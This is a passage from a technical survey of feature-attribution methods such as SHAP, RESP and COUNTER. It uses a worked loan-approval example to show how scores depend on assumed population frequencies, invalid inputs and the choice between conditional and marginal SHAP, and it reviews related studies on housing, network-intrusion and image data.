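More queries can reduce the sampling error in a score, but they cannot show how often each input occurs, because the classifier's answer depends only on the submitted input. Two banks with the same classifier give the same answer to every query, even if most applicants at one bank have high debt and hardly any do at the other. Learning which inputs are common requires records of real applicants or another outside source.

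Any score that averages a classifier's outputs over the population needs the frequency of each input as a weight. This applies to SHAP, COUNTER, the population version of the Banzhaf value and the expected-value version of RESP, but not to abductive explanations or Shapley values for a single reference input.

The earlier scores for the rejected loan applicant assumed that half the population has each flag. Suppose instead that the shares with a recent default, high debt and low income are d, h and l, and that the flags are still independent. The applicant's SHAP scores are then

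D: (1 − d)(4 − h − l − 2hl)/6

H: (1 − d)(1 − h)(1 + 2l)/6

L: (1 − d)(1 − l)(1 + 2h)/6

and 0 for the postcode. With all three shares at one half, these give 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24, as before. If h and l stay at one half, D scores 0.40 when 5% of the population has a default and 0.02 when 95% does. The classifier, the applicant and all sixteen outputs are the same in both cases.

Whatever the shares, D never ranks below H, because D's score minus H's is (1 − d)(1 − l)/2, which is never negative. By the same argument, D never ranks below L. The order of H and L does depend on the shares. H's score minus L's is (1 − d)(l − h)/2, so the rarer flag scores higher. The RESP scores for D, H and L become (1 − d)/2, (1 − h)/2 and (1 − l)/2, so their three-way tie at 1/4 came from the assumed frequencies.

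### The SHAP polynomial

In *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024) study how the SHAP score depends on the population, for any classifier with yes/no features and two classes. They assume that the features are independent, so the frequency of each feature is enough to describe the population. An input's probability is then a product with one factor per feature, either p or 1 − p, where p is that feature's frequency. A SHAP score is a weighted sum of such products, so no frequency is squared, and the score changes linearly when only one frequency changes. They call this formula the SHAP polynomial.

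If we know only a range for each frequency, the possible populations form a box with one dimension per feature. The score changes linearly when we vary one frequency and hold the others fixed, so we can always move that frequency to one end of its range without lowering the score. Doing this for every feature leads to a corner of the box. The highest score is therefore at a corner, and by the same argument so is the lowest. These two scores are the endpoints of the feature's SHAP interval.

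In their example, a classifier with features x, y and z accepts inputs that contain at most one 1. For the accepted input (0, 0, 0), the score of z is

p_z (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)/6,

where p_x, p_y and p_z are the probabilities that each feature is 1. The classifier treats the three features alike, so they all score 1/6 if every frequency is 1/2. Changing only p_z gives a different ranking.

| p_x | p_y | p_z | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
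|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0.083 |

Feature z ranks first when most inputs have z = 1 and last when z = 0 is common. Because z = 1 makes rejection more likely, learning that this input has z = 0 raises the expected output a lot in the first case but changes it little in the second.

For a box in which p_x is between 1/3 and 1/2, p_y is 1 and p_z is between 1/3 and 2/3, the score of z ranges from 5/36 to 8/27, or about 0.14 to 0.30. The score is highest when p_x is 1/3 and p_z is 2/3. We can't always choose the best end of each feature's range separately, because raising p_x increases the score of z if p_y is below 3/4 and decreases it if p_y is above 3/4.

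With n features there can be 2ⁿ corners, and no general shortcut is known for searching them. Exact SHAP scores for a decision tree are fast to compute when the frequencies are known. But Cifuentes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a score can reach a given threshold somewhere in a box is NP-complete even for decision trees, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The difficulty is finding a suitable corner, because a proposed one is easy to check. The proof encodes the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a few nodes of a network can touch all its links. Each corner represents a choice of nodes, and the polynomial contains a penalty for every link the choice misses.

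Deciding whether a feature's score is zero somewhere in the box is also NP-complete, as is deciding whether it is positive at one point and negative at another. Deciding whether one feature scores at least as high as another throughout the box is coNP-complete, which means a counterexample is easy to check but may be hard to find.

Two features' SHAP intervals can overlap even when one feature never ranks below the other, so comparing the intervals does not settle the ranking. If the loan frequencies can be anything from 0 to 1, D's score ranges from 0 to 2/3 and H's from 0 to 1/2, yet D never ranks below H. Computing the difference between the two scores at every corner is a reliable test, because this difference is also linear in each frequency.

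### The California Housing experiment

Cifuentes and colleagues tested how much this matters on the California Housing dataset, which has 20,640 records and eight features. They made the seven numerical features and the house value binary by splitting each at its average. The eighth feature became 0 for inland and 1 for anywhere nearer the ocean. A decision tree trained on 70% of the data predicted with 80% accuracy whether the house value was above average.

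They then estimated the frequencies as if they had only a sample of the data. They drew five samples of the same size and computed each feature's frequency in each sample. The range for a feature was the median of its five estimates, plus or minus their standard deviation. For 20 randomly chosen inputs, they computed the SHAP scores at all 256 corners of the box formed by these ranges. They repeated this with sample sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the data.

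For one input, median income and closeness to the ocean were clearly the top two features even with samples of 0.4%, about 80 records each. Their order was less certain, because income ranked first at 4 of the 256 corners. With samples of 6.4%, about 1,300 records each, closeness to the ocean ranked first throughout the box. The order of longitude and latitude was still uncertain at that size, with latitude below longitude at 179 of the 256 corners.

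With 6.4% samples, the order of the top three features still depended on the assumed frequencies for 4 of the 20 inputs. With 12.8% samples, or about 2,600 records each, the full ranking depended on them for 10 of the 20.

The tree and its outputs stayed fixed, so the frequencies alone caused these changes. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can depend on the estimated frequencies even with thousands of records. Twenty inputs are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. The 95% confidence interval is 27% to 73% for 10 out of 20 and 6% to 44% for 4 out of 20, and both intervals apply only to this tree and dataset.

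The box also has no stated probability of containing the true frequencies, and five samples give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. On the other hand, a ranking counted as dependent if it differed at just one of the 256 corners, which are populations with all eight frequencies at the ends of their ranges. A swap between two features with scores near zero also counted as a change in the full ranking, though few users would care about it.

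Cifuentes and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reason to expect independent features in this dataset. Longitude and latitude, for example, are clearly correlated, since California runs from northwest to southeast. The team's intervals cover errors in the frequencies but not errors from ignoring such correlations. Splitting features at the average may also affect the scores. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old in US health-coverage data whose age had a negligible SHAP score once it was grouped into ranges.

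All the samples came from the same dataset, so the experiment simulates having too few records from the right population, not using records from the wrong one. A bank that estimates its frequencies from last year's applicants could have millions of records and still get scores that do not fit this year's applicants. *RelShap* (2026) holds that using the training data instead of the full dataset has a negligible effect if their distributions match, and that the danger comes from heavily skewed or manipulated reference data. The housing results partly agree, since the intervals narrow as the samples grow, but nearly tied features can still swap ranks. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the reference dataset changes the distribution that the method approximates. Two analysts with different datasets can therefore get different scores without either making an error.

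### Intervals for uncertainty in the classifier

*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov, 2021) also reports SHAP scores as intervals, but the uncertainty it addresses is in the classifier's predicted probabilities, which are unreliable when there is little training data. It replaces each predicted probability distribution with a set of distributions and computes the range of scores that this set allows.

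Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, ask how the scores would change if a few training records with unknown labels were added to a decision tree. Suppose 20 of the 50 training records in one leaf belong to a class, so the leaf predicts 0.40 for that class. With two more records, the prediction could range from 20/52 (0.38) if neither belongs to the class to 22/52 (0.42) if both do. SHAP scores are linear in the leaf predictions, so their bounds can be computed efficiently. The user chooses only the total number of added records, and the method finds the distribution among the leaves that moves the score furthest.

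Zhu and colleagues keep the population fixed, so a narrow interval from their method is not evidence that a score would stay similar if the population changed. Their method also needs the tree's structure and the number of training records in each leaf, which an oracle does not supply. The intervals of Cifuentes and colleagues are the relevant ones for someone who can only query the classifier. If there are few features and the frequency ranges are known, that person can compute the intervals from queries alone.

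### Independent features or past records

Bertossi and colleagues compare two ways to turn a list of past records into a population. The product population keeps the frequency of each feature value in the records but draws the features independently, so it covers every combination of the observed values and loses all correlations. The empirical population consists of the records themselves, so it keeps the correlations but gives zero probability to every combination not on the list.

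The choice of population can determine whether an unused feature gets a nonzero score. The earlier sample of three contained the rejected applicant with all four flags, an approved applicant with high debt only, and another with low income only. In the product population, the rejected applicant's SHAP scores are 16/81 for D, 7/81 each for H and L, and 0 for the postcode. In the empirical population, they are 1/4 for D, 1/12 each for H and L, and 1/4 for the postcode. The postcode scores as high as D because the rejected applicant is the only one in the sample with a default and the only one from a listed postcode, so either fact identifies them. With three records this is an accident, but a large sample can contain the same pattern because the features are actually correlated.

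Exact SHAP scores are easier to compute for the empirical population than for the product population. Bertossi and colleagues prove that computing them for the product population is #P-hard, even when the classifier is a simple logical formula that one can read. For the empirical population, each payoff is an average over the records that match the applicant on the fixed features, and Bertossi and colleagues computed scores for up to 30 features. When many features are fixed, few records may match, so the average can depend on a handful of people.

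RESP compares inputs that differ in one feature, and the empirical population may contain no such pair. In the sample of three, no two people differ in just one flag, so every RESP score is 0, whatever the contingency.

Bertossi and colleagues prove that this is the normal case for a randomly chosen input. Their example has 30 features with ten values each and 10,000 records. By their bound, the probability of any nonzero RESP score with a contingency of eight features or fewer is at most about 1 in 5,000. (They print a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Counting the possible matches directly gives a probability of less than 1 in 10 billion, so the bound is loose. They argue that a contingency of more than eight features would no longer be a meaningful explanation.

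The theorem assumes the input is drawn uniformly from all combinations of values. Real applicants resemble past ones, so near matches will be more common in practice, though they may still be absent when there are many features. Bertossi and colleagues used the product population for RESP and the empirical population for SHAP in their experiments, so any difference they find between the two scores could come from the populations as well as the definitions.

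### Scores from labelled records alone

An applicant's lawyer or a journalist may have a list of past decisions but no way to query the classifier. *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2015) defines a measure for this situation. For each feature, it counts how often two records differ only in that feature and have different labels. For the full loan table, the counts divided by the number of records are 3/4 for D, 1/4 each for H and L, and 0 for the postcode. These match the coefficients of the equally weighted linear fit.

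The measure is derived from axioms. Shapley's axioms, the obvious candidates, don't work here because they force every feature's influence to be zero. The proof starts with classifiers that each accept only one input. If we add up such classifiers for every value of feature i, keeping the other features fixed, the sum doesn't depend on i, so i has no influence on it. By additivity, i's influences on the separate classifiers must then sum to zero. Symmetry between the feature's values makes those influences equal, so each is zero. Every classifier is a sum of these single-input classifiers, so by additivity i has zero influence on every classifier.

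Datta and colleagues therefore replace additivity with a weaker condition. If the rejected records are split into two separate groups while the accepted records stay the same, a feature's influence for both groups together must equal the sum of its influences for each group. The same must hold when the accepted records are split instead. Up to a constant factor, their measure is the only one that meets this condition, satisfies symmetry, and gives zero to features that never matter.

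The researchers tested it on Google's advertising system with twelve user profiles that combined two genders, three age groups and two languages. Simulated browsers collected 32,451 advertisements. Among the frequent advertisements, the largest influence was that of language on a Spanish advertisement shown only to browsers set to Spanish. But the researchers had created all twelve profiles themselves, so they could make every comparison they needed. The test was in effect a query experiment, and they call its results illustrative.

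This measure gave every feature zero influence when Sliwinski and colleagues applied it to 12,156 images of faces, with each pixel as a feature. The zeros follow from the axioms, under which a feature has no influence if no pair of records shows an effect. That includes cases like this one, where no two records differ in only one feature. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez, 2024) generalises the measure to let users group dependent features, but keeps this rule.

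Sliwinski and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the applicant x with every other record y, however many features differ. Their scores are

Σ (y − x) × α(distance between y and x) × s,

where s is 1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they do not, and α is a weight that the user chooses. A feature gets a positive score if people with higher values tend to have the applicant's label and people with lower values tend not to. For α they use one divided by the squared distance.

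Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further and define an explanation in terms of the population. They count a score as valid only if it comes from the unmodified data, without artificial inputs. Their method, DFAX, measures how common the applicant's value of a feature is among records with the same predicted class, and subtracts how common it is among all other records. For yes/no flags, this can be a difference between two proportions.

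The table applies these methods to the rejected applicant in the sample of three. The method in the first row requires queries, and the others use only the three labelled records.

| Method | D | H | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, product population | 16/81 | 7/81 | 7/81 | 0 |
| SHAP, empirical population | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Datta and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sliwinski and colleagues | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
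| DFAX, with proportions | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Each method that uses only the records either finds nothing or treats the postcode the same as the default. No formula could distinguish the two features without further assumptions, because they and the label have the same values on all three records. A classifier that rejects everyone from a listed postcode, and nobody else, would have produced the same list.

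Such scores describe how features and decisions are associated in the population, not how the classifier works. Li and Ting note that DFAX can also run on true labels instead of predictions, and then it describes the data without reference to any classifier. It can miss patterns in the data because it examines one feature at a time. If two independent flags each applied to half of applicants, and a bank rejected applicants with exactly one flag, DFAX would give both flags a score of 0, although together they determine every decision.

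DFAX nevertheless did well in Li and Ting's tests on ten datasets. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random values and recorded the classifier's predicted probability as they did so. A lower average is better, and the averages were 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the next best method and 0.57 for a random order. These tests rely on artificial inputs, which the definition rules out as a basis for explanations. Li and Ting defend this by separating the evaluation of a score from its construction. However, they also chose DFAX's smoothing setting by running the same kind of test on other inputs, which requires querying the classifier. The results may therefore overstate how well DFAX would work for someone who cannot query it.

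### Predicting SHAP scores without the classifier

Another way to make up for missing queries is to assume that the classifier resembles others. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) generated many artificial datasets from random causal graphs, trained a small neural network on each and computed its SHAP scores. They then trained a larger model, ExplainerPFN, to predict these scores from the inputs and the networks' outputs. Given a new table of inputs and predictions, ExplainerPFN estimates SHAP scores without querying the classifier that made the predictions.

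Fonseca and Stoyanovich compared ExplainerPFN's estimates with the exact SHAP scores of random forests, which combine many decision trees, on eleven real datasets. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. The best alternative method, which learned from ten correct explanations per dataset, had a median of 0.52, though ExplainerPFN did better on four of the eleven datasets. With random forests, no method trained on two correct explanations had a correlation above 0.42, although Fonseca and Stoyanovich report that two can be enough for high accuracy. ExplainerPFN's estimates got worse as the number of features grew, and they often got the relative sizes of the features' scores wrong.

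Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept that inputs and predictions do not determine the SHAP scores. They aim instead to estimate the average score across the classifiers and datasets that their training makes plausible. They call this being "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". A low correlation can therefore mean that the estimate is poor or that the classifier is unusual.

That average may be useful for a first look at a classifier nobody can query, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a model relies on race or gender, which is one of its proposed uses. In the sample of three, one possible classifier ignores the postcode and another uses only the postcode, so their average describes neither. A single query would distinguish them, because the first would approve an applicant whose only flag is the postcode and the second would reject the same applicant.

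## Unknown feature domains: queries about inputs that cannot occur

Many scores rely on mixed inputs, which combine some of the applicant's values with someone else's. If features are correlated, some mixtures describe people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The oracle's answers about these people still count towards the score. Anyone computing a score therefore has to know which inputs are valid and how common each one is.

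### A postcode that duplicates the default flag

So far, all sixteen loan inputs have counted as valid. Suppose instead that everyone with a recent default lives in a listed postcode and nobody else does. Then P always equals D, so only eight inputs are valid. D, H and L are still independent, and each is 1 for half the population.

The bank's classifier, which we call the default classifier, rejects an applicant if D = 1 or H = L = 1. The postcode classifier uses the postcode P instead of D, and rejects if P = 1 or H = L = 1. The two classifiers agree on all eight valid inputs and disagree on six of the eight invalid ones.

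Conditional SHAP draws the missing features from people who match the applicant on the fixed ones. Fixing P = 1 therefore implies D = 1, so fixing either feature at 1 guarantees rejection under both classifiers. For the applicant with all four flags, D adds to the payoff only if it joins before P. It adds 3/8 when it joins the empty set, which has weight 1/4, and 1/4 when it joins {H} or {L}, which each have weight 1/12. D's score is therefore 3/32 + 1/24 = 13/96, and P's is the same. H adds 1/8 when it joins the empty set and 1/4 when it joins {L}, so H and L each score 1/32 + 1/48 = 5/96.

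Marginal SHAP draws the missing features regardless of the fixed ones, which allows D and P to differ.

| Score | D | H | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP, either classifier | 13/96 | 5/96 | 5/96 | 13/96 |
| Marginal SHAP, default classifier | 20/96 | 8/96 | 8/96 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP, postcode classifier | 0 | 8/96 | 8/96 | 20/96 |

Under conditional SHAP, the postcode outranks high debt even when the bank ignores the postcode and uses debt. Marginal SHAP gives the ignored feature a score of 0 in both cases, but only by querying inputs that never occur. To estimate marginal SHAP, we draw a random person and switch their values to the applicant's one at a time. If that person has no flags and we switch D first, we get someone with a default and an unlisted postcode. The default classifier rejects this imaginary person and the postcode classifier approves them. Half of the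 rounds include at least one invalid input, and on average one query in six is invalid.

COUNTER has the same problem because it changes a single feature. For an applicant whose only flags are D and P, redrawing D changes nothing, because everyone who matches this applicant on H, L and P also has a default. D therefore scores 0. If we let D vary freely, it scores 1/2 under the default classifier, but that score depends on the label of an applicant who cannot exist.

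### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional payoff but approximated it with the marginal one, an approximation that is exact when features are independent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two controversial.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that scores should be defined by the marginal expectation, previously treated as an approximation, rather than the conditional expectation. In their simplest example, a function returns its first feature and ignores the second, which is an exact copy of the first. Each feature is 0 or 1 equally often. If both are 1, learning the second feature raises the conditional expected output from 1/2 to 1, so the ignored copy gets a conditional score of 1/4, the same as the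 original. Using marginal expectations, the copy scores 0 and the original scores 1/2.

In the causal argument behind the example, Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the values entered into the program. The entered values cause the program's output, whatever causes defaults in the world. If we set some values by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, the average output is exactly the marginal payoff. This requires no theory of how postcodes and defaults are related. An input that combines a default with an unlisted postcode is therefore a legitimate test of the program, even if no applicant fits it.

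Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models, where they took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal SHAP came closer to this score, but the formula is the marginal SHAP score of a linear model, so the comparison could hardly have favoured conditional SHAP.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (*True to the Model or True to the Data?*, 2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants an explanation that is true to the bank's model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by score. They then replaced as many as ten features with their averages, in that order, and measured the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result too was nearly certain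 in advance, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log odds by exactly its marginal score.

Their other case concerns scientific discovery, where the model is only a means of learning about the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also credits genes the model left out. However, marginal SHAP was about as good when they fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. That took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP took six hours.

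*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest case for conditional SHAP. If two models give the same output for every input that can occur, conditional SHAP gives them the same explanations. Marginal SHAP can explain them differently because it also uses their outputs for inputs that cannot occur. A learned model has had no training on such inputs, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

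Frye and colleagues tested this on outlier detection with artificial data. Each ordinary record contained 20 noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, which made up 1% of the data, the first five readings were of the opposite value. The detector found every outlier, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Marginal SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers with the least noise and for two thirds with the most, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP failed more because combining half of a record of zeros with half of a record of ones creates a new outlier. The detector flags it, and marginal SHAP assigns some of the relevance to features that were normal in the original record.

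Conditional SHAP had an advantage here because Frye and colleagues could sample directly from the known distribution that generated the data. The standard for a correct explanation was also about why the record was unusual, which is partly a question about the data.

Another of their experiments shows that conditional SHAP follows the data closely. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the questions, and calculated how much each question contributed to accuracy. The original forest's conditional scores, averaged over people, matched these contributions. This supports using the scores to find informative features, but it also supports Janzing and colleagues' objection, since we can learn little about what is peculiar to one model from scores that we can reproduce by training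 others.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) explains why learned models behave oddly on invalid inputs. It studies permutation importance, the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the records. In one simulation, nine of ten features affected the outcome through known coefficients, the tenth had no effect, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranked those two above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. The order was correct with linear models, and also with forests and networks when all the features were independent.

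In a smaller simulation that shows the mechanism, the outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁, so almost no records had a high x₁ and a low x₂. To predict for such a record, a tree uses the average of a distant group, which it may reach by splitting on either feature. The forest therefore responds to x₂ where there are no data, although it hardly does so elsewhere. The resulting importance can be defended as true to the model, since the forest does respond to x₂ there, but that response is a by-product of how trees extrapolate. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the corresponding point about marginal SHAP, that a model can match the true relationship wherever there are data and still have scores drastically different from those of the true relationship.

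Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the shuffled values conditionally on the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. Someone who can only query a bank's classifier cannot retrain it, and needs outside data to estimate the conditional distribution.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third approach, basing its scores on what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world. In its linear example, the scores equal the marginal ones if two features are correlated through a common cause, and the conditional ones if each feature affects the other. The approach requires causal knowledge that querying the classifier cannot provide.

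The two main versions therefore suit different users. If P always equals D, replacing the default classifier with the postcode classifier changes no decision, so someone who cares only about decisions loses nothing when conditional SHAP gives both classifiers the same scores. A regulator who has to establish whether the bank's program reads the postcode needs to tell the two classifiers apart.

### What valid queries can establish

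El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that the difficulty in the loan example is general. Their theorem, valid-query invariance, applies to any procedure that chooses each query and computes its scores using only the input to be explained, its random draws and the replies so far. If two classifiers, f and g, give the same replies to all valid queries, and the procedure makes only valid queries when it runs on f, then with the same random draws it gives f and g the same scores.

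The proof compares the two runs query by query. Both start with the same information, so their first queries are the same. That query is valid, so f and g return the same output, and the two runs still have the same information before the next query. The same reasoning applies to every later query, so both runs stop at the same point with the same transcript and produce the same scores.

Conversely, suppose that the reply to a particular invalid query can change the scores. Then two oracles that differ only in that reply agree on every valid input but get different scores, so the valid replies do not determine the scores. If the replies are labels or probabilities and any function counts as a classifier, two classifiers that give these replies always exist. If the replies are slopes, two such classifiers may not exist, because not every list of slopes belongs to a possible function.

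Symmetry supports a stronger conclusion for the loan example. Any procedure that treats all columns alike and makes only valid queries must give D and P the same score. Swapping columns D and P turns the default classifier into the postcode classifier but doesn't change the population or the applicant who has all four flags. A procedure that treats all columns alike therefore gives D under the default classifier the same score as P under the postcode classifier. If it also makes only valid queries, each feature's score is the same under both classifiers, so D and P tie. No refinement of conditional SHAP that meets both conditions can avoid this.

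Abductive explanations have the same limitation. If a guarantee only has to hold for valid inputs, {P} becomes an abductive explanation of the rejection under the default classifier, because everyone with P = 1 has a default.

One invalid query would show which feature the bank uses, because the default classifier approves an applicant whose only flag is P and the postcode classifier rejects the same applicant. However, a model may classify artificial inputs differently from real ones, so the result does not always reliably indicate how it makes decisions about real people.

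### The network-intrusion study

El-Mahmoud and colleagues then examined what happens in practice when a scoring method has to respect such rules. They used four datasets of network connections and three families of classifier: neural networks, random forests and boosted trees. Under their rules, for example, a connection's duration cannot be negative, its mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and TCP-specific flags must be 0 for any other protocol.

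Ordinary LIME randomly changes the input. Even small changes can break the rules, although Hooker and Mentch had said that local methods like LIME avoid extrapolation. The protocol-aware version first draws a protocol from the training data, then draws the other discrete features from connections that use that protocol. It randomly changes the continuous features and repairs any remaining violations before querying the classifier.

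The table shows repeatability, measured as the average overlap between the top features in repeated runs. A value of 1.0 means that every run gave the same set.

| Datasets | Settings | Ordinary LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS-2017 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the fall from 1.0 to 0.575, which shows that perfect repeatability can depend on how a method generates its queries. Repeatability rose from a low starting point in each of the other six settings. The protocol-aware version was therefore about equally repeatable in both groups, while ordinary LIME's repeatability varied widely.

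They also measured faithfulness by replacing top-ranked features with their averages and correlating the size of the scores with the fall in the classifier's output. The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, including all four with neural networks, and four of the five changes were from positive to negative. But the test can itself create invalid inputs. For example, setting a connection's maximum packet length to the dataset average may put it below that connection's minimum. The sign changes therefore do not necessarily mean that the protocol-aware explanations were worse. The invariance theorem also covers such tests, so if they depend on invalid queries, two classifiers that agree on all valid inputs can get different results.

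The study changed the sampling and the repair together and did not record how many queries broke the rules. So it shows that LIME's results depend on how it generates its queries, but not how much of the change came from removing invalid ones. The comparison also has no uncertainty estimates.

### When the possible values are unknown

In the loan example we knew every feature's possible values, and only some combinations were invalid. Someone outside the bank may not know all of these values. Suppose the postcode field accepts a third value, 2, for addresses that the bank could not verify, and the bank rejects everyone with that value. An auditor who knows only of 0 and 1 can make all sixteen queries and conclude that the bank ignores the postcode. More queries with the same two values will not correct the mistake.

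A wrong range can distort a score in a similar way. The bank rejects anyone whose debt-to-income ratio is above 0.4, so it rejects an applicant at 0.6. If we redraw the ratio uniformly between 0 and 1, 40% of the values lead to approval, so COUNTER is 0.4. If we assume that ratios go up to 2, COUNTER is 0.2. If we draw only from ratios between 0.5 and 1, COUNTER is 0, and the ratio appears not to matter even though it decides every case.

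For images and text, the problem is how to represent a missing pixel or word. Suppose we replace missing pixels with black in a picture of a white digit on a black background. Replacing a background pixel then changes nothing, so it scores 0, even though an empty space on the left may distinguish a 3 from an 8. With white replacement pixels, background pixels could get nonzero scores, but the replacements would also add strokes that nobody drew. With text, deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves a normal word with the opposite meaning, while deleting "bad" leaves a fragment.

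The all-zero reference, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues used for ordinary Integrated Gradients, raises the same difficulty. If the data have one flag for each protocol, an all-zero record is a connection without a protocol. The straight line from that record to a real TCP connection passes through records with fractional flags, such as 0.4 for TCP.

One can also fill the gap with pixels from another image. When Frye and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the results were jumbles of strokes, and their network made sensible predictions only when most of the original pixels were present. As an alternative, they trained a second network to predict the classifier's output from part of an image. Its mean squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.045 for filling in pixels from random images. Training the second network requires the classifier's outputs only on real images, but the network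 is an approximation, and its errors affect the scores.

### Rules supplied by experts

People who know a field can often say which combinations of feature values are impossible. Bertossi proposes writing this knowledge as constraints, giving every input that violates one a probability of zero, and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The expected values used to compute a score then exclude impossible clients, such as a twenty-year-old with a very large overdraft.

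In the loan example, two constraints are enough: nobody with a default has an unlisted postcode, and nobody without a default has a listed one. Applying them to sixteen equally likely inputs leaves exactly the population in which P equals D. Conditional SHAP then makes no invalid queries, but D and P still receive the same score, 13/96.

If only the first constraint is true, some people in listed postcodes have no default, and the result changes. Twelve inputs are then valid. If they are equally likely, the conditional scores under the default classifier are 73/288 for D, 29/288 each for H and L, and 13/288 for P. The postcode now ranks below debt but still gets some credit because it is correlated with defaults. An expert who wrongly added the second constraint would restore the tie and rule out the valid query that distinguishes the two classifiers. Omitting a true constraint instead lets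 the classifier's outputs for impossible inputs affect the score.

Repairing invalid inputs, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues do, also requires choosing which feature to change. Suppose we compute marginal SHAP but set P equal to D whenever they differ. D then gets 5/24 and P gets 0 under both classifiers, even if the bank uses only the postcode. If we set D equal to P instead, P gets 5/24 and D gets 0. Both repairs produce only valid inputs, and the choice between them alone determines which feature gets the credit.

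Some constraints are also safer than others. The range of packet lengths always equals the maximum minus the minimum, by definition. The link between postcodes and defaults is only a regularity in the population, which the next applicant could break. An input can obey every stated rule and still be unrealistic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between connections that satisfy their rules, connections that resemble real data, and connections that network traffic could produce, but they enforced only the rules.

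### Rankings across equally good models

The default and postcode classifiers also illustrate a theorem from *The Attribution Impossibility*, which concerns features that are nearly copies of each other. It considers a set of models and asks for one ranking of the features that meets three conditions. The ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever a model gives the first a higher score. It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This has nothing to do with the completeness that requires scores to add up to a given total.)

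No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the set score a pair of features in opposite orders. Under marginal SHAP, D scores higher than P for the default classifier, and P scores higher than D for the postcode classifier. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say D above P. If the ranking is also stable, it must place D above P for the postcode classifier too, which makes it unfaithful to that classifier.

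The proof does not rely on correlation, but correlation makes such pairs of models common. If two features carry almost the same information, a training algorithm can use either without losing accuracy, and may pick between them by chance. In a survey of 77 public datasets, *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable rankings in 68%. It also calculates that two training runs rank a pair of interchangeable features in opposite orders half the time.

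Its remedy is to train many models and average their scores, which gives up completeness. Averaging the marginal scores of the default and postcode classifiers gives D and P 10/96 each and H and L 8/96 each, so D and P tie again, and the postcode scores above debt. Conditional SHAP produced a tie from either classifier alone because it could not distinguish them.

The theorem does not limit what one can learn about a single fixed oracle. An applicant refused by the default classifier can get a ranking that is faithful to that classifier and orders every pair of features with different scores. The ranking does not need to fit models that the bank does not use. The theorem becomes relevant when the bank retrains the classifier. The new version might use the postcode instead of the default and still make the same decision about every valid applicant. The main reason for the refusal, according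 to the marginal scores, would then change, although the bank would treat everyone as before.

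## Experiments in which there is a reference answer

The proofs show that a score can mislead, but not how often this happens with trained classifiers, which may be very different from the pairs of models constructed to share a score. To find out how well scores work in practice, researchers compare them with a reference answer obtained in another way.

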